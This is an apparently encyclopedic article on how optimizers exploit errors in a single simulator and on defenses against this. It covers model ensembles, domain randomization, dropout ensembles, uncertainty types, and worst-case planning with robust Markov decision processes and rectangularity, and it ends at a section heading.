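# Model ensembles and domain randomization as defenses against exploiting a single simulator

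## How an optimizer exploits a single simulator

Model ensembles and domain randomization are two techniques for choosing a plan of action in simulation so that it still works in reality. Engineers use simulators because real trials are slow, costly or dangerous. A simulated walking robot, for example, can fall ten thousand times without damage. But every simulator has errors, and a plan tuned in only one simulator can come to depend on them. An ensemble replaces the simulator with several separately trained models of the same thing. Domain randomization keeps one simulator but randomly varies parameters such as friction, mass and motor delay during training. Both methods require a plan to do well in many plausible versions of the world before anyone relies on it in the real one.

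Below, "simulator" and "model" both mean anything that predicts the results of an action, whether engineers wrote the physics by hand or a neural network learned it from recordings.

### Policies, rewards and returns

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by acting and receiving a score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the position and speed of every joint of a robot, and the agent takes an action. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives a number for how good the step was. A policy, loosely called a plan, is the rule that picks the action. It assigns a probability to each action in each state, or after each history of observations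 if the agent cannot see the full state.

The return of a policy is the total reward it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the score of a policy π is

J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the average runs over all the chance events. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step the sum comes to 10, and in general it comes to 1/(1 − γ). That number goes by the name of the effective horizon, since it measures roughly how many steps ahead still matter.

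During training, a simulator replaces the real transition model, so the sum above is computed from the simulator's predicted states. The optimizer (the search procedure that adjusts the policy) only tries to increase that sum, whether the increase comes from skill or from an error in the simulator's transition model.

### Why the search ends up at the errors

Suppose three models each predict the return of three plans for the same task. The last column shows the return each plan would actually earn, which nobody knows when choosing a plan.

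| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Someone who owns only Model 1 picks plan B, expects 12 and gets 1. Plan C would have earned 7. Model 1 is exactly right about A, 2 too high about C and 11 too high about B, so its average error is a little over 4. The average is no guide to the damage, though, because the user never executes an average plan. Taking the maximum picked out the one plan that the model got badly wrong. (Choosing with all three columns in view needs a rule, and there are several to choose from.)

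This happens even when a model has no overall bias. Suppose two plans are both worth 5, and the model's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is 6 in three cases out of four and 4 in the other, so it averages 5.5, half a point above the true value. With ten such plans, the highest estimate is almost certain to be too high. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the general result for decisions made from data and calls it the optimizer's curse, the name Smith and Winkler gave it in 2006. Underestimates do not cancel the effect, because underestimated plans are usually not chosen. Nobody tries them, so the errors are never discovered.

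The problem is worse when an optimizer searches for a policy in a simulator than when it chooses from a short list of plans. Even a small controller has a thousand or so adjustable numbers, so the optimizer compares an enormous number of candidates. A learned model is also least reliable where its training data are thin, and a policy influences which states it visits, so the search can move it into those regions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the learned model lets the agent pass through a wall. The route through the wall is shorter, so it earns more reward, and training reinforces it. Researchers use the term model exploitation when a policy scores well in a model because of the model's errors but performs badly in reality.

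### The fireball game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case. The task is a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 over 100 rounds.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded a random policy playing 10,000 rounds. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory that carries over from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. They then used the second network as a playable copy of the game and evolved a simple controller with 1,088 parameters inside it. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference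 version of the work, adds that each generation held 64 candidates, each scored by its average over 16 rounds in the copy. The controllers never played the real game during training.

In the first experiments, this produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some rounds. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements extinguished it. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point to the model's inaccuracy in states unlike its training data. They also point to their use of the second network's internal memory as an input to the controller, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. With this input, the search could find movements that put the memory into a state that produces no fireballs.

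Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add noise to the copy of the game. The second network gives a probability distribution over the next frame, with several distinct possibilities (a monster shoots, or it does not), and the copy of the game samples from it. A temperature setting controls how random the sample is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
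|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |

Anyone who chose a controller by the middle column would have picked the one with the worst real score, slightly below the score for moving at random.

At a temperature of 0.10, random draws almost never leave the most likely branch, and the monsters fail to shoot whatever the player does. Nearly any policy would get close to a perfect score there, so that row of the table seems to reflect a broken game more than a clever trick. At higher temperatures, draws also reach the branch where fireballs appear. A trick for extinguishing them presumably needs the network's memory to pass through a particular sequence of states, which random draws keep interrupting. Dodging still works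 despite the noise, so training rewards it. The noisy model is also harder than the real game because its fireballs move erratically, which would explain why the controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model.

Too much noise makes the copy so difficult that the controller learns little, and the real score had already dropped at 1.30. Ha and Schmidhuber needed rounds in the real game to see that 1.15 was the right setting, because the middle column doesn't show it.

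### Robots trained inside video models

The same thing happens with much larger models. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained video models to predict what a robot arm's cameras would show after a given movement, then used reinforcement learning inside those models to improve policies for jobs such as folding a towel. Their main model learned from 30 hours of the robot handling objects without supervision, while a comparison model learned from human demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. The most common mistake of models trained on human data was showing success where the real attempt failed.

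In several runs inside comparison models, the policy partly collapsed into actions that were useless or nonsensical in reality but scored highly in the video. Surprisingly, many of these policies still worked on the real arm. Yin and colleagues guess that the exploited situations rarely arise in reality, so what the policy learned about them goes unused. In other runs, however, long training raised the score in the model while real success fell. Yin and colleagues suggest using real trials to decide when to stop training early. Training inside the main model worked much better, raising real success rates by as much as 65%. The broader data clearly helped, though they do not claim to have removed the errors.

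### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

These cases leave open whether a good enough model would be safe. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, answer with a definition and a theorem. Two models M and M′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_M′(π′) > J_M′(π).

This means that the two models strictly rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If M′ is reality, plans B and C are such a pair, because Model 1 scores B at 12 and C at 9, while their true scores are 1 and 7. The definition is broader than the everyday sense of exploitation, since it requires only that a reversed pair exist, whichever policy the optimizer chooses.

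Under the theorem, two non-trivial models that are not equivalent are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. A model is trivial if every policy earns the same return in it. Two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, ties included. Roughly, a set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and all the policies that differ from it by small changes in the action probabilities.

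The proof compares which small changes to a policy raise its return in each model. If the direction of steepest improvement differs between the two models at some policy, some small step from that policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the policies before and after the step are a reversed pair. If the directions are the same everywhere in the open subset, the smoothness of the return implies that both models rank all policies in the same order, which contradicts the assumption.

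Under the theorem, if two models rank policies differently, there must be a pair of policies that they rank in strictly opposite order. This is more than a tautology because the rankings could otherwise differ only in their ties, with one model scoring two policies equally and the other scoring one of them higher. The theorem also holds among policies that are close to the best and among policies that are almost deterministic, so discarding bad or erratic policies does not rule out a reversal. It does not cover a finite set of policies such as A, B and C, where the models' scores have to be compared to establish a reversal.

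What the theorem proves is that a reversal exists. It does not prove that the reversal is large, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concedes that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety. For size there is a second result, the safe horizon. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the two models' probabilities for what happens next can differ, for any state and action. Then no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both models as long as

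1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the right-hand side is 10 steps. This square-root rule is a simplification, and the exact formula gives 11. The guarantee weakens quickly as the horizon grows. For the same 1% error, at a horizon of 10 steps the exact bound on a reversal is about 0.8 out of a possible return of 10, and at 100 steps it is about 50 out of 100.

Those are worst cases, and the paper constructs a two-state example that reaches them. Its other examples fall well below them. In one pair of three-state models with a horizon of 10 and a very large δ of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the exact bound was 8.79. In another pair, the largest reversal was 4.35 and the bound was 8.52.

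Robotics researchers had reached a similar view of the horizon from practice. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies in a video model. It reports that small errors early in a long simulated run build up until the video shows successes that never happened, and the policy then learns to produce those. It therefore starts many runs from recorded moments close to the decisive contact, so that the model has less to predict. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a phone-packaging job by training the job's four stages in separate short runs. Success on the real robot rose from 30% to 75%, but other parts of the method changed too, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the short runs.

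Exploitation does not always appear. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a two-link pendulum swing-up task. It attributes this to a short prediction horizon and to replanning at every step, which lets the controller correct for the model's errors. The result comes from three training runs on one task, and the paper acknowledges that its models of other tasks may be less accurate.

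## Building a set of plausible models and choosing a plan across it

A plan that exploits an error in one model usually scores worse in a model without that error. In the maze where the first network lets the agent pass through a wall, a second, separately trained network may well predict a solid wall, and the shortcut then earns nothing. The models used for this check form the plausible set, and each is called a member. A model is plausible if nothing known about the real system rules it out. For learned models, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) defines a plausible model as one that agrees with the recorded data wherever there are data, so members can differ everywhere else.

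### What varies and what stays fixed

There are several ways to make a plausible set, and they differ in what changes from one member to the next.

| Method | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | Initial weights, order of the data | Data, network design, training goal |
| Resampled data | Also which records each network learns from | Origin of the data, network design, training goal |
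| Draws from a Bayesian posterior | The whole model, with likelier models drawn more often | Data, prior assumptions |
| Ranges of physical parameters | Friction, mass, delays, textures | Equations, software |
| Dropout in one learned simulator | Which parts of the network are switched off | Trained weights, data |
| Different physics engines | Numerical methods for contact and motion | Task, reward, description of the robot |

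A neural network starts with random weights and is trained on small random batches of data, so two runs on the same data produce networks that fit it about equally well but can differ in situations it doesn't cover. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, rely on random starting weights alone to make their models differ.

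Resampling, or bootstrapping, adds a second source of variety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) give each network its own dataset by drawing N records at random, with replacement, from the N available. In each dataset, some records appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. Five networks were enough in all their experiments. According to *Uncertainty-aware Model-based Policy Optimization* (2019), training on different subsets keeps the networks' predictions diverse while data are scarce, and the predictions converge as each network's error shrinks.

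A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate model, and after seeing the data raises the probability of the models that predicted it well. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. For neural networks, calculating the exact posterior usually requires too much computation, so Ni and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble whose members are given equal probability.

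*Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) distinguishes two forms of domain randomization. One changes what the agent observes, such as lighting and textures, and the other changes the physics, such as friction. Neither may turn the task into a different one. Domain randomization also needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, but a learned network has no setting for properties such as friction.

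Wellmer and Kwok replaced the set of separately trained models with dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They trained one model of a game with 5% of its units off, then kept dropout on, at 10%, while a controller practiced inside the model. Each pattern of missing units, or mask, makes slightly different predictions, so a single network acts as an ensemble with billions of members. In the real car-racing game, a controller trained this way scored 625, against 399 for one trained in an ordinary single model and about −50 for random driving. In the fireball game, the scores were 933 with dropout and 849 with an ordinary model. Ha and Schmidhuber had reported 1092 in the fireball game at their best temperature, but Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce that result.

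The variety seems to explain the gain, rather than better accuracy, because the car-racing model trained with dropout was less accurate on test data than the ordinary one. When Wellmer and Kwok averaged the predictions of many masks, which turns the set back into one model, the racing score fell to −56. Each score comes from a single selected controller, so it's unclear how much repeating the training would change it.

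Using different physics engines can vary assumptions that randomizing parameters cannot, such as how the software computes a collision. In *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) argue more generally for combining models from different sources. Building any simulator involves choices about modeling assumptions, data collection and design, so a combination of simulators may come closer to reality than any one of them.

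### Lack of knowledge and randomness in the world

Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a table whose friction nobody has measured. The table also shakes a little, differently each time. We could learn the friction from a few measurements, but we couldn't predict the next shake however many we took. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the world is called aleatoric.

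Disagreement among the models in a plausible set is meant to capture only missing knowledge. Five correct models of a fair die all agree that each face has a one in six chance, although the next roll is random. To represent this randomness, Chua and colleagues have each network predict a probability distribution with its own mean and variance. In a noisy environment, the variance from one network can mix randomness with missing knowledge, which is why *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes resampled ensembles as the practical way to separate the two.

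The separation uses a standard identity:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

Suppose one member predicts that the cup slides 1 meter and another predicts 2 meters, each with a variance of 0.01. The randomness contributes 0.01 to the total variance and the disagreement contributes 0.25, so nearly all the uncertainty is about friction.

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on simulated control tasks and found that using an ensemble and predicting distributions both helped. Ensembles of networks that predict distributions did best on all but the simplest task, and single networks that predict only one outcome did worst. A single network that predicts a distribution ranked slightly above an ensemble of networks that don't, so some of the benefit often credited to ensembles comes from modeling randomness.

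The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. Wind gusts are random to a model with no wind sensor, but adding a sensor makes them partly predictable. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that neither kind is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample to the definition, often found in textbooks, of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. All the training data come from one situation, where the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to a hidden bit (0 or 1). In a second situation, the outcome equals the bit. A single record from the second situation would reveal the bit, but even a million more from the first would not help predict the outcome there. Similarly, a robot's recordings from dry floors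 may never be enough to predict how it will slip on wet ones.

Young also proves that disagreement between networks can be a poor measure of missing knowledge. If training makes all the networks predict the same thing, disagreement falls to zero even where the answer is unknown. In one experiment it fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty did not change. If the networks fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a training setting. Disagreement can still be a useful signal, as in a small test by Ni and colleagues, where an ensemble disagreed about ten times more on an action missing from the data than on one the data covered.

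### Three conditions for coverage

A plausible set helps only if it bears some relation to reality, and "coverage" can mean at least three things.

The strictest condition on the set is that it contains an exact model of reality. A set of simulators with friction from 0.2 to 0.6 meets this condition if the real friction lies in that range and everything else in the simulator is exactly right. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) proves that if the set contains the true transition probabilities, a policy's worst-case return across the set is no higher than its true return. A set of five trained networks will almost never meet this condition.

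Under the mixture condition, reality is a weighted average of the members:

P(next | s, a) = w₁P₁(next | s, a) + … + w_K P_K(next | s, a),

where P₁ to P_K are the members' probabilities for the next state after action a in state s, and the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages with constant weights the convex hull. Modi and colleagues also let the weights depend on the state and action, since one simulator may be accurate on flat ground and another on stairs. They write θ for the largest mismatch that remains under the best weights, counting errors in both transitions and rewards. If θ is zero, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy, and the number of real trials it needs does not grow with the number of states. If θ is above zero, the guarantee weakens in proportion to it. The algorithm has to learn the weights from those real trials,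 so the simulators alone are not enough.

The bracketing condition concerns one plan at a time. It holds for a policy π if

lowest J_k(π) ≤ J_real(π) ≤ highest J_k(π),

where J_k(π) is the return of π in member k. The plans from the first section meet this condition without meeting the strictest one. Their true returns are 6, 1 and 7. The three models predict 6 for plan A, between 1 and 12 for plan B, and between 5 and 9 for plan C, so every true return lies within its range. But no model predicts 6, 1 and 7 together, so reality is not a member. If each plan is a single action, no constant mixture works either. Getting B right would require putting all the weight on Model 2, which predicts 8 for plan C.

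If reality is a member of the set, the other two conditions follow. But the mixture condition does not guarantee bracketing when a plan has several steps. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and plans to try door 1, then door 2 if the first is locked. In one simulator only door 1 opens, and in the other only door 2 opens, so the plan earns 1 in both. If both doors are locked in reality, the plan earns 0. Reality is still a mixture of the two simulators, with weights that depend on the state, because it matches the second at door 1 and the first at door 2.

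### Rules for choosing across the set

Each plan has several predicted returns, so choosing a plan requires a rule for combining them. The table applies four such rules to the three plans, with two different weights for the last rule.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all members | 6 | 5 | 7.3 | C |
| Worst member | 6 | 1 | 5 | A |
| Average of the two worst members | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | C |
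| Average minus 1 × standard deviation | 6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | A |
| Average minus 0.5 × standard deviation | 6 | 2.5 | 6.5 | C |
| True return | 6 | 1 | 7 | |

The standard deviation measures how far the three predictions typically lie from their average. It is 0 for A, about 5.0 for B and about 1.7 for C. The choice switches from C to A when the weight passes about 0.78, and nothing in the models determines the right weight. (Many methods for learned models subtract a penalty at every step, based on disagreement about the next state, instead of one based on the spread of whole returns.)

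No rule in the table picks B. The worst-case rule picks A, whose true return is one point lower than C's, because Model 3's prediction for C is too low. The average rule picks C but is more fragile. If Model 1 had predicted 20 for B instead of 12, B's average would have been 7.7 and the rule would have chosen it. A single member with a large enough error can still decide the outcome, and an optimizer searches for such errors. The average of the two worst members excludes Model 1's prediction for B, however high it is.

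Caution can also reduce returns, as Ni and colleagues illustrate with a two-armed slot machine. The data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty for disagreement between models makes the agent pull that arm forever, even if the second is much better. A policy that maximizes the average return over the ensemble and remembers past payouts instead tries the second arm briefly, then keeps whichever is better. This trial gains much more when the second arm is better than it loses when the second arm is worse.

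*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy with the best average performance across the models needs memory of what has happened so far, because each new observation shifts weight toward the models that fit it. On 33 standard datasets, the method of Ni and colleagues performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new best results on 7. It was strongest on low-quality data, where the recorded behavior leaves a lot of room for improvement. But trying an unfamiliar action is riskier for a robot than for a slot-machine player, who loses only one payout on a bad pull, because the robot may not get a second attempt.

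### Training against randomly chosen members

When a search covers millions of possible policies, scoring each one in every member gets expensive. A cheaper method is to pick members at random during training. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, ran an early test of this with deep networks. Their method, ME-TRPO, repeats a cycle:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for a humanoid) and add the results to the data.
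2. Train all the networks on the same data, with different initial weights and a different order of batches.
3. Simulate the policy, choosing a random member to predict each next state, and improve the policy on these simulated runs.
4. After every five updates, count the members in which the policy's return has risen. Continue while the share is above 70%, and return to step 1 if it stays lower for 25 updates.

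With five members, the policy has to improve in at least four. On the three plans, the check would rightly reject a move from A to B, which is an improvement only in Model 1. It would also reject a move from A to C, which is an improvement in only two of the three models, or 67%.

The tests used six simulated bodies, including a swimmer, an ant and a humanoid, and the physics simulator MuJoCo stood in for the real world. With one network instead of an ensemble, the swimmer's predicted return rose during policy training while its return in MuJoCo fell. Kurutach and colleagues compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 networks and found that performance improved as they added more, most clearly on the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) and the ant. These tasks need more complex models, which are easier to exploit. ME-TRPO matched methods that learn without a model while using roughly a hundredth of the data.

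Surprisingly, stopping by the true return in MuJoCo was not the best option. It ended each round too cautiously, so the policy explored little and the next networks were trained on poorer data. This is a problem only when the policy also gathers the training data.

Kurutach and colleagues also varied how the simulation uses the ensemble members. Following the average or median prediction did not prevent exploitation, and the half-cheetah's performance fell late in training. Using one random member for a whole simulated run also left exploitation possible. Picking a new random member at every step was the most robust method.

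Sampling one ensemble member per run implements the average rule exactly, because the expected score is the average of the members' returns. Resampling the member at every step instead trains the policy in a single new model, an equal-weight mixture of the members. The policy then rarely gets several consecutive steps in the same flawed member, which some exploits require.

Other experiments disagree on whether it is better to switch models at every step or once per run. Chua and colleagues saw only small differences between ways of simulating with an ensemble. Wellmer and Kwok got better scores on the fireball game by changing the dropout mask at every step than once per run (933 against 786). With two separately trained networks on the racing game, however, switching at every step scored −78, while switching once per run scored 398, about the same as a single network. Their controller reads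 the network's internal memory, and the two networks store information there differently, so switching at every step scrambles what the controller reads.

Bayesian methods usually use one ensemble member for a whole simulated run. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this, as do Ni and colleagues. Real physics does not change from one step to the next, and a policy with memory can learn which member it is in only if that member stays the same throughout the run.

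The length of the simulated runs matters too. *When to Trust Your Model*, a successor to ME-TRPO, reports that an ensemble with short runs was enough to prevent exploitation in its experiments. Ni and colleagues use runs of 64 to 512 steps and end each one when disagreement gets too high. Short runs failed in their method because the agent then relied more on its own inflated estimates of later rewards.

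### Choosing the most favorable member

To encourage exploration, some algorithms score each plan by the ensemble member that predicts the best result for it. An agent that assumes the best about unfamiliar actions will try them in the real environment and learn from the result. Of the three plans, this rule picks B, which has the highest single prediction, 12.

Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea with an ensemble of neural networks. At each step, they gave every member the same state and action and kept the highest predicted reward and the most promising predicted next state. They then ranked the members by accuracy on held-out data and found that this rule selected the least accurate ones most often. These members' predictions lay farthest from the ensemble's average, and an extreme prediction is more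 likely to be the highest.

In experiments by Pacchiano and colleagues, adding members to the ensemble slowed learning. The average number of steps needed to solve a pendulum-balancing task rose from 2,000 with three members to 2,775 with five and 5,850 with ten. They then excluded members whose predicted return was too far from the ensemble's average. With a tight limit on that difference, the selection rule chose members almost equally often, and ten members needed 3,300 steps. Three members were still faster, at 1,850. In ME-TRPO, which chooses members at random, larger ensembles helped.

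## Judging a plan by the worst plausible model

The opposite rule scores a plan by the worst result any member of the ensemble predicts for it. If one member rates a plan too high, the score doesn't rise, because a lower prediction from another member sets it. But an inaccurate member can still set the score by rating the plan too low, and the planner may then miss a good option.

The worst-case objective is to find the policy π that achieves

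max over π of [ min over M in the plausible set of J_M(π) ],

where J_M(π) is the return of π in member M.

### Why the worst case bounds the true return

The argument for this objective is short. If reality is one of the members, the minimum over all members cannot be higher than the return in reality:

min over M of J_M(π) ≤ J_real(π).

A policy with a worst-case return of 5 therefore earns at least 5 in reality, on average over many runs. This bound holds for every policy, including the one that an optimizer picks out of millions. A long search in a single model favors policies whose returns the model overestimates, but the worst-case return is never an overestimate, so searching longer does no harm.

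The argument has three premises: reality lies in the set, the reward function is correct, and the planner has found the true minimum.

The coverage premise can be relaxed to the lower half of the bracketing condition, which requires some member to predict a return for the chosen policy no higher than the true one. Plans A, B and C all meet this condition, although no member is exact. When engineers estimate the set from data, they can only make coverage probable. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build a region that contains the unknown transition probabilities with probability 1 − β, then choose the policy with the best worst case over that region. With probability at least 1 − β, this policy earns at least its worst-case return. The proof, an exercise in Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes of the same title, needs only the inequality above, which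 holds whenever the region contains the true probabilities. The guarantee assumes that the data come from the same process the policy will face, and moving a robot to a new kind of floor breaks this assumption, however small β is.

The reward function is the same on both sides of the inequality. If the reward for a delivery robot leaves out broken cups, a route that breaks cups in every model can still have a high worst-case return, and adding more transition models doesn't help. A planner who is unsure about the reward can include several reward functions in the set, and Grand-Clément describes reward uncertainty as somewhat easier to handle than transition uncertainty.

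Finding the true minimum is easy for five trained networks, because the planner can simulate the policy in all five, leaving only sampling noise. It is much harder if friction can take any value between 0.2 and 0.6 at each of a thousand locations. A search that misses the worst member overestimates the minimum, so its result is no longer a lower bound. An optimizer that trains against a weak search can also exploit it by finding policies whose worst members the search tends to miss.

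### Robust Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of one known table. The idea goes back to at least 1973, but the main algorithms come from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002 technical report; 2005 journal article) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both describe planning as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks, from the set, the transition probabilities under which that policy does worst.

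Let P(s, a) be the set of possible distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s. The value V(s) of a state is the best worst-case return from there on, and it satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ].

The algorithm starts from any guess for V. For each action in each state, it finds the distribution in P(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value, then keeps the action in that state for which this value is highest. Each pass over all the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge.

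Suppose we estimate from the records that a robot crossing a ledge has a 0.7 probability of reaching a goal worth 10 and a 0.3 probability of falling, for a return of 0. A detour is worth 6.5 for certain. An ordinary planner values the ledge at 7 and crosses it. If the set allows the probabilities to shift by 0.1, the adversary lowers the chance of success to 0.6. The ledge is then worth 6, so the robust planner takes the detour.

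Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness requires practically no extra computation. Iyengar measured a larger slowdown. On random problems with 500 states, the robust algorithm took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long (650 seconds against 136), though Iyengar notes that neither program was optimized.

Iyengar also shows how to size the sets from data. If a state and action occur together n times in the records, their set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, and that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the confidence level applies to each set separately. With 100 sets at 95% confidence and independent errors, the chance that all of them contain the truth is only about 0.6%. The bound may well hold even if a few sets miss the truth, because the adversary makes the least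 favorable choice in every set at once. A formal guarantee of 95% confidence for the whole problem, though, requires about 99.95% for each set.

### Rectangularity

The equation for V(s) works only if the adversary's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices at others. This property is called rectangularity, because in a rectangle the choice of one coordinate does not restrict the other.

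Many physical unknowns do not behave this way. Suppose a floor's friction is either low everywhere or high everywhere, and a plan has two steps. The first step loses 4 points if friction is low, and the second loses 4 if it is high.

| Friction at step 1 | Friction at step 2 | Total loss | Possible on this floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4 | Yes |
| High | High | 4 | Yes |
| High | Low | 0 | No |
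| Low | High | 8 | No |

If friction is the same in both steps, the worst-case loss is 4. A rectangular set also allows low friction in the first step and high friction in the second, which raises the worst-case loss to 8. The resulting lower bound on return is valid, because the set includes both real possibilities, but it is needlessly low. A planner using this bound would choose a detour that always loses 6 over a plan that loses at most 4.

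Iyengar gives an example with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its color. Suppose between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix. A rectangular adversary, however, can assume 15 blue balls when calculating the chance that the ball is not green (1/2), then 45 blue balls when calculating the chance that a ball known not to be green is red (2/5). Multiplying these gives a 1/5 chance of red, which no such urn could produce.

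Rectangularity is more reasonable when each state's probabilities are estimated from separate records, because the errors are then roughly independent. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Wiesemann and colleagues showed that dynamic programming still works under this version. Grand-Clément's notes show that, in a certain sense, no weaker condition is enough.

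A rectangular adversary can also change the friction at a place on every visit, though friction usually stays the same between visits. Nilim and El Ghaoui considered both the fixed and the changing version of the problem in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The fixed version suits statistical estimation better but seemed hard to solve, so they solved the changing version to get a bound on the fixed one. Iyengar proved that both versions give the same worst case for a policy that follows the same rule at every visit to a state.

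For policies with memory, the worst-case return can depend on whether the adversary must keep one ensemble member or can switch between them. In an example by Grand-Clément, an agent chooses between two actions at every second step. In one member, the first action always earns 1 and the second earns nothing, and in the other member the rewards are reversed. The best policy without memory tosses a coin each time, and with γ = 0.9 its worst-case return is 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, observes the reward and then always takes the right action has a worst-case return of 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. If the adversary could switch members at every visit, memory would not help. Someone who plans against a switching adversary therefore sees no benefit in learning about the real system while acting in it.

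### The difficulty of linked uncertainties

Searching only the consistent members means dropping rectangularity. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that for general sets, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is then NP-hard. No known method solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the result holds even for convex sets, which usually make optimization easier, and the paper assumes s-rectangularity throughout.

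Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, that calculating the worst-case return can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The states are cities joined by one-way roads, and a traveler with no decisions to make earns 1 at every visit to the home city. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each city must sum to 1, and so must those on the roads into it. The condition on incoming roads links the cities' probabilities, so the set is not rectangular. To keep the return low, the adversary delays each visit home as long as possible. The average time between visits can't exceed the number of cities, and the return reaches its minimum only if some route passes through every city exactly once before coming home. With five cities and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.44 if such a route exists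 and higher if it does not. Calculating the worst case therefore settles whether the route exists, and deciding that is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The result does not apply to a short list of models, where the planner can simulate a fixed policy in each. Some larger sets may also be easier to handle. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the sets in one standard hardness proof combine many separate constraints, and it studies sets with a single overall limit on the deviations. In the friction example, a limit allowing only one step to go badly would bring the loss back to 4.

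### Training on the worst sampled models

The exact algorithms have to go through every state, which is impractical for most robots. Three methods from 2016 to 2022 instead train neural networks against unfavorable models. Their benchmark results are out of date, but each method searches for a bad case in a different way.

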